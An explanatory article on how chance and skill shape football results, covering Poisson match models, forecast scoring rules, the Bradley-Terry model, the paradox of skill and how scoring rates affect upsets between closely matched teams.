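# Chance and skill between closely matched teams, and the limits of forecasting league tables

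## Basic ideas of strength, chance and forecasting

The result of a match depends partly on how good the teams are and partly on chance. A much better team usually wins, but when two teams are nearly equal, chance largely decides the result, and the winner is hard to predict however much is known about them. Statisticians, economists and physicists have tried to measure how much chance matters, mostly in association football (soccer), where a match lasts 90 minutes, typically produces two or three goals and can end in a draw.

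*Skill and Chance in Association Football*, a five-page 1968 paper by Charles Reep and Bernard Benjamin, is an early statement of the question. Reep had been recording every action on the ball at football matches in his own shorthand since 1950. Benjamin was a senior government statistician and, according to Lyons (2018) in *The Charles Reep and Bernard Benjamin Paper 50 Years On (1)*, a president of the Royal Statistical Society. They counted the completed passes in each passing move and found that the counts closely followed the negative binomial distribution, a formula for events that happen at random. Pollard (2019), who worked with both men on a 1971 sequel, takes this to imply in *Invalid Interpretation of Passing Sequence Data to Assess Team Performance in Football* that chance had a large part in how long a move lasted. Reep and Benjamin also noticed that the share of shots that become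 goals is nearly constant over many matches but varies widely within a single match, so the team that shoots more can easily lose. Lyons (2018), in *Chance and goal scoring in association football*, quotes their conclusion that "chance does dominate the game and probably most similar ball games".

Hill (1974), in *Association Football and Statistical Inference*, gave a simple reason to soften that claim. He compared the final 1971–72 tables with forecasts that the magazine *Goal* had made before the season began, and found a significant positive correlation. This would not be expected if results were pure chance. Hill still allowed for "a considerable element of chance", and hardly anyone since has argued that results are all chance or all skill. The disagreement is over the proportions, and to some extent over what "chance" means.

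### How a league works

Most of the evidence comes from leagues. The Premier League, England's top division, has 20 teams. Each plays every other team once at home and once away (a double round robin), which makes 38 matches per team and 380 in all. A win earns three points, a draw one and a defeat none. The table ranks teams by total points, then by goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded). The top team is champion. The bottom three drop into the division below (relegation) and three teams from that division replace them (promotion), so every season starts with three teams that have no top-division results from the year before. Germany's Bundesliga works in much the same way, with 18 teams and 306 matches.

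Every team in a league faces the same opponents, so the final table is about as fair a comparison as sport offers. A single match is less even because one team plays at home. In the Bundesliga seasons from 2016/17 to 2023/24, home teams won 45.5% of matches, drew 24.3% and lost 30.2%, and scored 0.38 more goals per match than their visitors (Schank, Voigt and Orthey, *During and after COVID-19*, 2024). *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) reports similar English figures of 46% home wins, 25% draws and 29% away wins over 28 seasons and 10,640 matches.

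Researchers have suggested many causes for this home advantage, including the crowd's effect on players and referees, the visitors' journey, and familiarity with the pitch. The empty stadiums of the pandemic offered a test of the crowd's effect, but the results were mixed. Schank and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared in the last nine rounds of the 2019/20 German season, then returned almost in full the next season, although the stands were still mostly empty. In England the unusual season was 2020/21, when away teams won 40% of matches and home teams 38%, according to Sky Sports' *Home advantage is on the wane in the Premier League*. For forecasting, the cause of the advantage matters less than its consistency. *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast* (2020) treats the advantage as the same for every match within a season, to an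 excellent approximation, so a forecaster can allow for it with a single number.

### Why strength has to be estimated

*On skill and chance in sport* (Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi, 2021) treats a team's strength as latent, meaning that it can be estimated but not observed, and as relative to the strength of its opponents. *Understanding uncertainty* (2008), in the mathematics magazine Plus, defines a team's true quality as the average number of points per match it would collect over infinitely many matches. Other researchers use average goal difference in the same way. A real season has only 38 matches, so its results give only an estimate of these averages.

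Coin tosses show how the uncertainty in an average shrinks as results accumulate. If a head counts as 1 and a tail as 0, the average, or mean, is 0.5, and every toss lands 0.5 away from it. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.25. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here 0.5, and is in the original units. The variances of independent events add up, so 100 tosses have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, which means 50 heads, give or take five or so. For 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is 50, which is ten times as large, but there are a hundred times as many tosses, so the uncertainty in the *share* of heads falls from five percentage points to half a point. Halving the error in an average takes four times as many tosses.

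*Towards the perfect prediction of soccer matches* (2012) expresses a team's average goal difference over a run of matches as its strength plus a random part, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of matches. Early in a season the random part is still large, so the table can be a poor guide to the teams' strength.

LibreTexts' *Regression Toward the Mean* gives the example of a test that mixes history questions with guesses at coin tosses. The top scorer probably knows a lot of history and probably also guessed luckily. In a second test the knowledge carries over but the luck does not, so the best prediction of the second score lies between the first score and the average. This is called *regression toward the mean*. Similarly, the team at the top of the table in October is probably good, but probably not quite as good as it looks.

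Forecasters can correct for chance by pulling every estimate of a team's strength toward the average, and pulling harder when there are fewer matches. *Soccer* (2010) does this by multiplying the observed goal difference by a factor smaller than one. In the standard version, the factor is the variance of true strengths across the league divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the random part. Suppose, for illustration, that strengths have a variance of 0.3 and the random part of a single match has a variance of 3. After ten matches, the random part of the average has a variance of 3/10 = 0.3, so the factor is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. A team that has outscored its opponents by one goal per match gets a rating of half a goal. After 30 matches, the factor is 0.75.

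Skipping this step can make forecasts worse than ignoring the teams altogether. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* used the first 10 to 30 rounds of each of those 28 English seasons to forecast the rest. One method was maximum likelihood, which picks the strengths that make the results so far most probable, without any pulling. Early in the season, its forecasts were very often worse than a naive forecast that gave every match the same long-run frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins, because it fitted a moderate amount of data too closely.

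The *Poisson distribution* is a simple model of the number of goals in a match. Suppose each minute has about a 1 in 32 chance of producing a goal, the figure in Soccermatics' *Unavoidable randomness*. Over 90 minutes that averages 2.8 goals. If goals come at random moments at a steady rate, averaging λ per match, the probability of exactly k goals is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. With λ = 2.8, about 6% of matches have no goals, 24% have two, and 15% have five or more. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is about 1.7 goals, more than half the average. Many models of football matches give each team its own rate. The steady rate is a simplification, and Reep, Pollard and Benjamin acknowledged in 1971 that earlier goals affect the chance of another.

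### Three meanings of chance

A formula for random events can fit football results even if nothing in football is random in the way a die roll is. People use "chance" in at least three ways, and they often switch between them when arguing about luck in sport.

In its narrowest sense, chance refers to results produced by a randomising device, such as dice, a roulette wheel or a shuffled pack of cards, which is designed so that no player can influence or foresee the result. Football uses almost no such devices apart from the referee's coin toss before kick-off, so people who say a match "is a lottery" are speaking figuratively.

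Chance can also mean small events that nobody controls, such as a gust of wind, a shot deflected by a defender's leg, or a rebound that falls to an attacker. *Quantifying the role of chance in professional football*, a study from the German Sport University Cologne, examined 7,263 Premier League goals from 2012/13 to 2018/19 and found such influences in 46% of them, with a larger share among the goals of weaker teams. Martin Lames had earlier found about 47% for one season in both England and Germany. These percentages measure how many goals involved an uncontrolled event, which is different from how much of football is decided by luck. Both counts include long-range shots, which players choose to take and practise, and a defender's mistake may owe something to a good attacker. The results also depend on which events the researchers chose to list.

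Finally, chance can mean whatever a given forecaster cannot foresee, so it depends on what that forecaster knows. A goalkeeper's secret injury is chance to the public but not to the club doctor. Fischer and Heuer (2024), in *Match predictions in soccer*, use a similar meaning. Their "random effects" include the small number of goals, which lets a single refereeing decision settle a match; red cards and injuries during play; and absences and tactics on the day whose effect is hard to quantify. Some of these absences and tactics are public knowledge before kick-off, so a better-informed forecaster would treat less of their effect as random.

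Comparing chance with strength therefore requires specifying who the forecaster is. The convenient choice is an imaginary person who knows exactly how strong both teams are. Chance is then the part of the result that this person could not foresee. It includes deflections and anything else on the day that the teams' strengths don't determine, even if somebody in the dressing room could have known about it.

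### Forecasts as probabilities

If part of the result is unforeseeable, a sensible forecast gives a probability to each possible result instead of naming a winner, for example 60% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 15% for an away win. These probabilities also indicate the match's *outcome uncertainty*, or how open it is beforehand.

Judging such a forecast is harder than judging a tip, because a 60% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the home team loses. The usual measure in football is the *ranked probability score* (RPS), in which lower is better. It puts the results in order (home win, draw, away win) and compares running totals of the forecast with running totals of what happened:

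RPS = ½ [(p_H − a_H)² + (p_H + p_D − a_H − a_D)²]

Here p_H and p_D are the forecast probabilities of a home win and a draw, and a_H and a_D are 1 if the corresponding result occurred and 0 otherwise. The forecast above has running totals of 0.60 and 0.85. If the home team wins, the true totals are 1 and 1, the errors are 0.40 and 0.15, and the score is ½(0.16 + 0.0225) = 0.091. If the away team wins, the true totals are 0 and 0, and the score is ½(0.36 + 0.7225) = 0.541. The table compares this forecast with the naive one built from the English long-run frequencies.

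| Result | Forecast 60/25/15 | Forecast 46/25/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.091 | 0.188 |
| Draw | 0.191 | 0.148 |
| Away win | 0.541 | 0.358 |

The bolder forecast scores better in one row and worse in two, but one match cannot show which forecast is better, as Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*. That depends on the true probabilities. If they are 60/25/15, the bolder forecast averages 0.184 over many such matches and the naive one 0.203. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) notes that the RPS is strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities give the best average score. Even they average 0.184 rather than zero, because the result of each match is partly down to chance. The two forecasts differ by only 0.02 per match on average, while single scores range from 0.09 to 0.54, so it takes a great many matches to tell a good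 forecaster from a mediocre one.

Wheatcroft's main objection to the ranked probability score (RPS) is that it takes the order of results into account. Its defenders say that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is, so a forecast that leaned toward the draw deserves some credit when the home team wins. Wheatcroft replies that considering this closeness doesn't help to evaluate forecasts. He prefers the *ignorance score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result and ignores the probabilities given to the other two. In his experiments, it identified perfect forecasts faster than the RPS did. The RPS has remained standard, though *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) also reports a logarithmic score because of his argument.

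Bookmakers publish forecasts too, in the form of prices. Decimal odds give the amount a winning bet returns per unit staked, so a £10 bet at odds of 2 returns £20. One divided by the odds is the implied probability, as *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) explains. If a match has odds of 1.80 for a home win, 3.60 for a draw and 4.50 for an away win, the implied probabilities are 0.556, 0.278 and 0.222, which add up to 1.056. The excess over 1, here 0.056, is the bookmaker's margin, called the *overround*. The simplest way to remove it is to divide each probability by the total, which gives 0.526, 0.263 and 0.211.

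This method assumes that the bookmaker adds the margin in proportion to each probability, which may be false. Shin's method, from the early 1990s, allows for bettors with inside information, and *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) proposes lowering each implied probability by the same number of standard errors. The choice of method can shift a forecast slightly, which matters when good forecasters differ only slightly. Odds are a demanding benchmark under any method. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) cites evidence that they are the most accurate source of probability forecasts available for sport.

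## Why a contest between equals is said to be a game of chance

Home advantage aside, a forecaster who knows that two teams are equally strong has no reason to favour either of them. People often conclude that such a match is a game of chance. The reasoning behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. The strengths of two teams affect who wins only through the gap between them.
2. Two equally strong teams have no gap.
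3. So their strengths cannot explain why one of them won and the other lost.
4. Whatever part of the result strength does not explain is chance.
5. So chance decided which team won.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the argument depends on steps 1, 2 and 4, and there are reasonable objections to all three. Even if the argument works, it is about a single match, while "game of chance" usually describes a whole game or sport.

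### Does only the gap matter?

Step 1 matches a standard formula, the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each competitor a positive number s for its strength, and then

P(1 beats 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

A team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 2 with probability 3/5. So does a team of strength 300 against a team of strength 200, because only the ratio of their strengths matters. According to Jerdee and Newman's *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023), Bradley and Terry described this model in 1952 without knowing that Zermelo had introduced it in 1929.

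The formula gives each of two equally strong teams a 1/2 chance of winning, as would many other formulas. Suppose the probability of winning is some function f of the difference d between two teams' ratings. If there are no draws, the two teams' chances of winning add up to 1, so f(−d) = 1 − f(d). At d = 0 this becomes f(0) = 1 − f(0), so f(0) = 1/2. This result depends only on symmetry, so it holds for equally rated teams at any level.

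These formulas use only *relative* skill, which is how good a team is compared with its opponent. *Absolute* skill is how well it plays by some fixed standard, such as passing accuracy or running speed. If every team in a league improves in the same proportion, absolute skill rises but the probabilities stay the same. Win rates don't measure absolute skill either. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, compare poker with Bezique, a card game with a small following. The best players of each may win equally often, but the best poker players are more skilled because they beat rivals who study the game for years.

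A more serious objection to step 1 is that strength may not be a single number. Styles can clash, so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The Bradley-Terry model cannot produce this, because it would require s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A. Gilbert and Wells point out that skill has several dimensions, and that chess players can be weak against some openings and strong against others. Two football teams could therefore have identical records against the rest of the league, yet one could be the clear favourite when they play each other.

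The best reply is that the gap in step 1 has to be the gap between these two teams in this match. If A's style gives it a foreseeable edge over B, they are not equals for this purpose, and the argument doesn't apply to them. But "equal" then means that each team has the same chance of beating the other, and a league table cannot show that. Cycles in past results don't show much by themselves either. If three equal teams play each other once, without draws, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle appears by chance a quarter of the time.

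### No two teams are exactly equal

Scarf and colleagues remark that in reality two competitors cannot be equally strong. Read strictly, then, the argument does not describe any real match.

It still matters because near-equality has nearly the same effect as equality. In the Bradley-Terry model, a team that is 22% stronger than its opponent (1.22 against 1) wins 55% of games. In a best-of-seven series, which ends when one team has four wins, the stronger team wins with probability

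0.55⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.45² + 20 × 0.45³) ≈ 0.61

The four terms in the bracket cover series in which the stronger team loses no games, one, two or three before its fourth win. A team with a 55% chance of winning each game therefore has a 61% chance of winning a seven-game series, and the weaker team still wins the series about four times in ten.

A team that wins each game with probability 0.55 needs to play about 270 games to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Each game changes its lead by +1 or −1, with an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and a variance of 0.99. After n games the expected lead is 0.10n wins and its standard deviation is √(0.99n). The chance of being ahead reaches 95% when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps.

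| Strength ratio | Wins one game | Wins best-of-seven | Games needed to be ahead with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 51% | 52% | about 6,800 |
| 1.22 | 55% | 61% | about 270 |
| 1.50 | 60% | 71% | about 65 |
| 3.00 | 75% | 93% | 9 |

Edges this small are common in real games. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, rated players of chess, poker and several online games from their results. Among people who had played at least 100 matches of backgammon on a gaming site, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent won 55.2% of the time and needed 43 matches to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. Among all the poker players in their data, a player one standard deviation better won 50.9% of the time and needed 1,405 matches to have the same chance.

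Variance also shows how little strength matters in a single game with a 55% favourite. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an even game has a variance of 0.25, the same as a coin toss, and a game with a 55% favourite has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Knowing both teams' strengths exactly therefore removes 1% of the variance, compared with 25% for a 75% favourite. So when teams are nearly equal, chance decides almost everything, which is only a small correction to the argument's conclusion. A small edge can still be worth having over many games, as it is for professional poker players.

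### Two equal chess masters

Chess has no dice, hidden cards or wind to introduce chance. Two masters of exactly the same strength usually draw, so equal strength does not by itself make the winner random.

Lichess' *Winning Probabilities in Chess* has a formula that allows for draws. If d is player A's lead in rating points, the probability that A wins is

10^(d/400) / (10^(d/400) + k + 10^(−d/400))

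where k controls how often games end in draws. With k = 2, a lead of 350 points gives A a 78% chance of winning, a 21% chance of a draw and a 1% chance of losing. With equal ratings, the numbers are 25%, 50% and 25%. The earlier result that equals each win half the time applies only to games that somebody wins. Jerdee and Newman had to delete the draws from their chess and football data, between 10% and 30% of the matches, before fitting their model.

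Step 3 therefore needs careful wording. Equal strength can help explain why two masters drew, but not why one beat the other. The example also shows that equal strength doesn't by itself make results random, since two perfect players would get the same result every time they played with the same colours. Equals can produce a random winner only if something other than strength varies from game to game.

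In human chess, the variation comes from which moves the players happen to consider. Bill Robertie, a world backgammon champion, compares this in Backgammon Galore's *Luck in Chess* to two people searching a dark forest for treasure, one with a wide flashlight beam and one with a narrow beam. The person with the wide beam is the favourite, but the other might stumble on the treasure first. If the flashlights are identical, the winner is whoever happens to look in the right place. As early as 1927, Sir George Thomas called the idea that luck plays no part in chess "quite a fallacy", in a remark reprinted in Chess Notes' *Luck in Chess*.

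### Is the rest really chance?

"Chance" in step 4 means everything that strength leaves unexplained, including how well a team plays on the day, even though the winners usually do play better. Gilbert and Wells separate a player's skill, which changes slowly, from performance, which can vary a great deal between games, and they count the variation in performance as luck. They borrow an example from the book *Characteristics of Games* (2012). One player chooses an eight-digit number, and the other has ten seconds to name the digit at that position in π. The game has no randomising device, but nobody can work out the answer in time, so the second player has to guess. A correct guess is a better performance than a wrong one, but it is still luck. Gilbert and Wells also imagine a machine that picks its chess moves at random. Over an unimaginably long time it would occasionally beat Magnus Carlsen,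 the former world champion, but it would be odd to credit it with great skill for that one game.

Football is less clear-cut than guessing digits of π. A striker may really be sharper this Saturday, and the coach may have noticed it in training. If the difference is foreseeable, the teams were not equal that day and step 2 fails. If nobody could have foreseen it, it is chance in the sense used here. But it would be circular to infer from a win that the winners were better that day and then use this to explain the win. "Better on the day" only explains a win if there is other evidence for it, such as good form that carries over into the next match.

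Tactics raise a similar problem. Rock-paper-scissors has no dice either, but the safest strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which is why people without a coin use the game to settle disputes. A penalty kick is similar because the kicker and the goalkeeper must commit at almost the same moment, and each wants to be unpredictable. Gilbert and Wells accept that some people are good at exploiting other players' habits in rock-paper-scissors. If a football coach consistently outguesses opponents, this will show up in the team's results and therefore in its estimated strength.

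A tactical surprise that works only once is harder to classify. Someone thought of it, so it was hardly luck in the everyday sense. But a forecaster who knew only the teams' strengths could not have foreseen it, so it counts as chance under the definition. Step 4 restates this definition. The argument establishes that something other than a difference in strength decided the match, and a coach might reasonably object to calling all of that "chance".

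Two equal teams may also try equally hard, which leaves the result to luck. Lazear and Rosen (1981) modelled this kind of contest in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* to explain why firms pay prizes, such as promotions, for doing better than a colleague. In their model, each of two contestants chooses how much to invest in skill, μ, at a cost C(μ). A contestant's output is μ plus a random component, and whoever produces more gets the larger prize, W₁, while the other gets W₂. Contestant 1 wins if the difference in skill, μ₁ − μ₂, is larger than contestant 2's random component minus contestant 1's. Identical contestants make identical choices, so the difference in skill is zero, each wins with probability 1/2, and "the outcome is purely random in equilibrium".

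This doesn't make effort pointless. Each contestant keeps investing until the cost of a little more skill equals what it would gain:

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here g(0) measures how much a little extra skill raises the chance of winning when the two contestants are level. Anyone who invested less than their opponent would win less than half the time, but both invest the same amount, so effort doesn't decide who wins. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) extends the model to any number of equally able contestants. Again they all make the same effort, so "the winner is the luckiest player".

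These models assume that sport contains luck, and show that, if it does, effort won't necessarily break a tie. Real teams may also differ in effort for reasons the models leave out. In May, a team fighting relegation may well run further than an opponent with nothing left to play for. But a forecaster could foresee this difference too, so the two are not equals in that match.

### A match decided by chance and a game of chance

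The argument therefore supports a limited conclusion about a match between near-equals. It doesn't follow that football or chess is a game of chance. In a game of chance, the gap in skill makes no difference however large it is. Jerdee and Newman's version of the Bradley-Terry model makes this easy to see:

P(win) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is the difference between the two players' ratings. The *luck parameter*, α, is the share of games in which a coin toss effectively decides the winner. In the remaining games skill matters, and β controls how much. Guessing coin tosses has α = 1, and chess presumably has an α close to 0. But when the players are equal, d = 0 and the formula gives α/2 + (1 − α)/2 = 1/2 for every value of α. Each player has an even chance of winning whether the game is pure chance or pure skill, so their results cannot show which it is.

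Replacing one of two equal players with a beginner shows whether a game depends on skill. In chess between masters, the remaining master would win virtually every game, but in guessing coin tosses the odds would stay the same. *Characteristics of Games* uses a similar idea to measure skill, imagining a line of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. For chess the line might have 10 to 15 people, and for the dice game Yahtzee two or three.

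Jerdee and Newman fitted their formula to results from six games and sports, including international football, professional basketball and tennis, and found little evidence that α was above zero in any of them. Luck can still matter a great deal in football, because their α covers only the chance that an infinitely good player would lose, not ordinary upsets between similar teams. They also warn that α is hard to estimate in sport, because a lot of luck and a group of similar players produce much the same pattern of results.

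Any measure of skill that relies on results has this problem, and it can matter in court. A US gambling law, for example, applies to prizes that are "predominantly subject to chance". To define "predominantly", Duersch and colleagues used the spread of players' ratings as a measure of skill, and created a benchmark by replacing half the results in a chess database with coin flips. The spread in poker was well below that of this "50%-chess", and similar to that of chess with about three in four games replaced. But they acknowledge that if all chess players were equally skilled, their method would classify chess as a game of pure chance.

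Gilbert and Wells accept that the amount of luck in a game depends on who is playing, so they define it for a particular population. A game has a lot of luck if knowing who a player is helps little in predicting how that player would do against a random member of the population. Online games often match players so evenly that everybody wins about half the time, but they are not pure luck, because a professional would still easily beat a novice. For this reason, Gilbert and Wells consider opponents drawn at random from players of all standards. By this test, two equal Premier League teams are playing a game of skill, since either would beat almost any other team in the country and needed great skill to get into the league. For predicting the match between them, though, the relevant population is just those two teams.

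### The paradox of skill

Like a match between two equal teams, a league of similar teams is a game of chance, though to a lesser extent. Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, popularised this idea as the *paradox of skill* in his book *The Success Equation* (2012). In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that "as skill improves, luck becomes more important in determining outcomes." He credits the idea to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wanted to know why nobody in major league baseball hits .400 any more.

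A batting average is a player's hits divided by official attempts, so .400 means a hit in 40% of them. Several players reached .400 over a season in the early twentieth century, but nobody has since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. In *Losing the Edge*, a 1983 magazine essay, Gould rejected the idea that the old players were better. He noted that the American League's overall average had hardly changed, at .259 in 1911–20 and .257 in 1951–60. He thought the whole game had become more standardised, with better pitching, fielding and batting, and that the differences between players had shrunk. If so, the worst averages should also have moved toward the league average.

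Gould checked this by hand, taking the five highest and five lowest batting averages among regular players in each league and year. The best were 91 points (thousandths) above the league average in the nineteenth century, 81 points from 1901 to 1930, and 69 points after that. The worst were 71 points below the league average early on, but only about 35 points below it by the middle of the twentieth century. Their gap widened again in the 1970s, which he attributed to the arrival of new teams. The league average stayed stable, as one would expect if it depends on relative skill, since batters and pitchers were improving together.

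Mauboussin added luck to Gould's account of shrinking variation by treating a player's average as skill plus luck. To apply this to league points, suppose that chance alone would spread teams' final totals with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that differences in strength alone would also spread them by 8. Variances add, so the total variance is 64 + 64 = 128, and chance accounts for 50% of it. If the teams become more alike and the spread from strength falls to 4 points, the total variance is 64 + 16 = 80, and chance accounts for 80%. If all the teams are equally strong, chance accounts for 100%, which extends the argument about two equal teams to a whole league. The calculation doesn't depend on how good the teams are in absolute terms.

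So convergence matters, and improvement matters only if it makes players more alike. The name "paradox of skill" somewhat obscures this. Mauboussin's evidence includes the Olympic men's marathon. Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012), a review of his book, reports that the winning time fell by about 25 minutes between 1932 and 2008, while the gap between first and twentieth place fell from 40 minutes to 9. These figures don't quite prove that luck matters more now, because better preparation might also have reduced the random part of the runners' times.

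The case is stronger in baseball, because part of the luck there comes from the limited number of attempts each batter gets. A batter with a true average of .260 and 500 attempts will have a season's average that varies by about 20 points from chance alone, and better coaching cannot change that. But players don't always become more equal in skill. Nelson (2020), a critic of the paradox, notes that Mauboussin's book makes an exception for basketball, where the spread has grown. If the spread of strength in the imaginary league rose from 8 points to 16, chance's share would fall from 50% to 20%, even if every team had improved.

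## How a sport's scoring turns a difference in strength into a result

Chance has more influence on a result when the teams are close in strength and when a match produces few scores. If a football team and a netball team are each 10% stronger than their opponents, the netball team is much more likely to win, because a netball match produces about 100 goals and a football match about three. The usual way to calculate the difference is with the *Poisson match*, a model in which each team scores at random moments, at its own average rate and independently of the other.

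### From strengths to results

The model comes from Maher's *Modelling association football scores* (1982). Earlier researchers had rejected the Poisson distribution for football in favour of the negative binomial. Maher gave each team its own attacking and defensive strength, and found that independent Poisson distributions then described the scores reasonably well, apart from some small systematic differences.

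Scarf, in *Football scores, the Poisson distribution and 30 years of final year projects*, explains why two strengths per team are a sensible choice. Each fixture in a league happens once a season, and by the next season the players and the conditions have changed. A forecaster who treated every Premier League fixture separately would have to estimate 380 numbers from a season of 380 matches. Maher's model needs only 41, which are two for each of the 20 teams and one for home advantage. (Strictly it is 40, because strengths are relative.)

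Suppose that team A averages 1.6 goals against an ordinary defence on neutral ground, and that opponents score 0.8 times as often against A as they do against an ordinary defence. For team B the two numbers are 1.25 and 1.0. Playing at home multiplies a team's scoring by 1.25. When A is at home to B, the rates are:

A: 1.6 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 2.0 goals
B: 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0 goal

So A is twice as strong as B in this match, with home advantage included. The Poisson formula then gives the probability of each number of goals:

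| Goals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (average 2) | 14% | 27% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| B (average 1) | 37% | 37% | 18% | 6% | 2% |

Because the two counts are independent, the probability of any score is the product of two entries. A 1–1 draw has a probability of 0.27 × 0.37, or about 10%. Adding up 0–0 (5%), 1–1 (10%), 2–2 (5%), 3–3 (1%) and the rarer high-scoring draws gives a 21% chance of a draw. Adding up the other scores gives A a 61% chance of winning and an 18% chance of losing. If the two teams were equal, averaging 1.5 goals each, each would have a 38% chance of winning, and the chance of a draw would be 24%.

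In the return match, A's rate falls to 1.6 and B's rises to 1.25. A is still the favourite but wins only 46% of the time and loses 30%.

Skinner and Freeman (2009), in *Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?*, point out that a team's scoring rate can vary during a match without invalidating the model, because only its average matters. A rate that depends on the score is a problem, because the goals are then no longer independent.

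### Why the number of scores matters

Baker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) note in *The binomial-match, outcome uncertainty, and the case of netball* that once the total number of scores is fixed, a Poisson match is a series of small Bradley-Terry contests, one for each score. A team that is 10% stronger than its opponent wins each contest with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. A football match is therefore like a three-game series, and a netball match like a hundred-game series, in which the favourite has a 52% chance of winning each game.

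With an average of three goals a match, the 10% stronger team averages 1.57 goals and its opponent 1.43. The stronger team wins 41% of the time, draws 24% and loses 35%. With an average of 100 goals, the teams average 52.4 and 47.6, so the expected lead is 4.8 goals. The variances of the two scores add up to 100, so the standard deviation of the lead is 10. The stronger team wins 66% of the time, draws 4% and loses 30%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

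| Average scores per match | 10% stronger: win / draw / lose | Twice as strong: win / draw / lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% / 47% / 25% | 38% / 45% / 16% |
| 3 | 41% / 24% / 35% | 61% / 21% / 18% |
| 12 | 51% / 11% / 38% | 85% / 6% / 9% |
| 100 | 66% / 4% / 30% | over 99.9% / almost never / almost never |

A team 10% stronger than its opponent would need a match with about 1,200 scores to have a 95% chance of winning, whereas a team twice as strong as its opponent would need only about 27.

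Playing for longer has the same effect as scoring faster, because the model depends only on the average number of scores. A half-length match in a sport that averages 12 scores has the same probabilities as a full-length match in a sport that averages six.

Scarf, Parma and McHale prove in *On outcome uncertainty and scoring rates in sport* that when each team's score follows a Poisson distribution, the stronger team's chance of winning approaches 100% as the scoring rate rises, however small its advantage. This holds if the ratio between the two teams' scoring rates stays the same. If the stronger team's expected lead instead stayed at half a goal, more scoring would not help it.

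Researchers studied 1,366 rugby union matches between the eight leading nations from 1960 to 2016. The number of scores per match more than doubled over that period, which they attributed partly to better kicking, balls and pitches. They worried that this made rugby too predictable, so they simulated the 2015 World Cup 10,000 times under different scoring rules. They counted a result as a surprise if the losing team's win rate in a simulated league was 20 percentage points higher than the winner's. Under the current rules, 5% of matches were surprises. This rose to 9% when tries and penalties were worth nothing and matches were decided mainly by the kick that follows a try (the conversion), and to 17% when those kicks also succeeded half as often. New Zealand remained the best team throughout, but its chance of winning the tournament fell from 50% to 36%. Draws rose from 2% of matches to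 21%. The researchers present these numbers as an illustration, since real teams would change their tactics under such rules.

### Where football sits

Lower scoring helps the weaker team only up to a point. If there are almost no goals, nearly every match ends 0–0, and the weaker team hardly ever wins. Its chance of winning is highest at an intermediate scoring rate. In their 2021 comparison of four sports, Scarf and colleagues conclude that football's scoring rate is roughly at this level. They assume that in a typical match the stronger team averages two goals and the weaker team one. IMA's *A Point on Conversion*, a summary of the rugby research for general readers, calls this a "2–1 game".

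If each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a team facing an opponent twice as strong is most likely to win when matches average between two and two and a half goals. Its chance is then about 19%, and it is still 18% at three goals, so a small change in football's scoring would make little difference. The Premier League averaged 2.8 goals a match in 2018–19 and 3.3 in 2023–24, according to *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence* (Nolan, Barreto-Souza and colleagues, 2026).

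A team facing an opponent only 10% stronger, however, has its best chance of winning, about 38%, when there are around 11 scores. With three goals its chance is 35%, because so many matches are drawn. So football's scoring is close to ideal for an underdog facing a much stronger team, but between near-equals it mainly produces draws.

### Uneven leagues and open matches

People often confuse outcome uncertainty with *competitive balance*, which is how similar in strength the teams of a league are. In a model that only has wins and losses, one determines the other. In a model with scores, Scarf and colleagues argue, outcome uncertainty depends on three things: the scoring rate, the spread of strengths, and whether one team's score tends to rise with the other's. They place four sports as follows:

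| Sport | Scoring rate | Spread of strengths | Dependence between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (soccer) | Low (about 3) | Very high | Negligible |
| Rugby union | Moderate (about 12) | Moderately high | Not known |
| Australian football | Moderately high (about 24) | Low | None found |
| Netball | Very high (about 100) | Moderate | Yes |

One measure of the spread of strengths in a league is the standard deviation of teams' wins in a season divided by the average number of wins, with a draw counted as half a win. The Premier League had the largest spread of the four leagues compared. Its low scoring lets weak teams win now and then, and its long season gives luck more time to even out, so both should have made the spread smaller. The finding that football is unbalanced therefore looks solid. The netball figure is less reliable because the seasons were few and short.

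Football matches can therefore be unpredictable even when the teams are unequal. A team that is twice as strong as its opponent fails to win about four matches in ten. With the same gap in strength, it would fail to win only about 15% of matches at rugby's scoring rate, and would practically always win at netball's. Scarf and colleagues speculate that this is why football's administrators can tolerate unequal teams. The Australian Football League, which has about eight times as many goals as football, caps clubs' spending on wages and shares out new players through a draft. Scarf and colleagues add that the evidence on whether such measures make leagues more equal is mixed.

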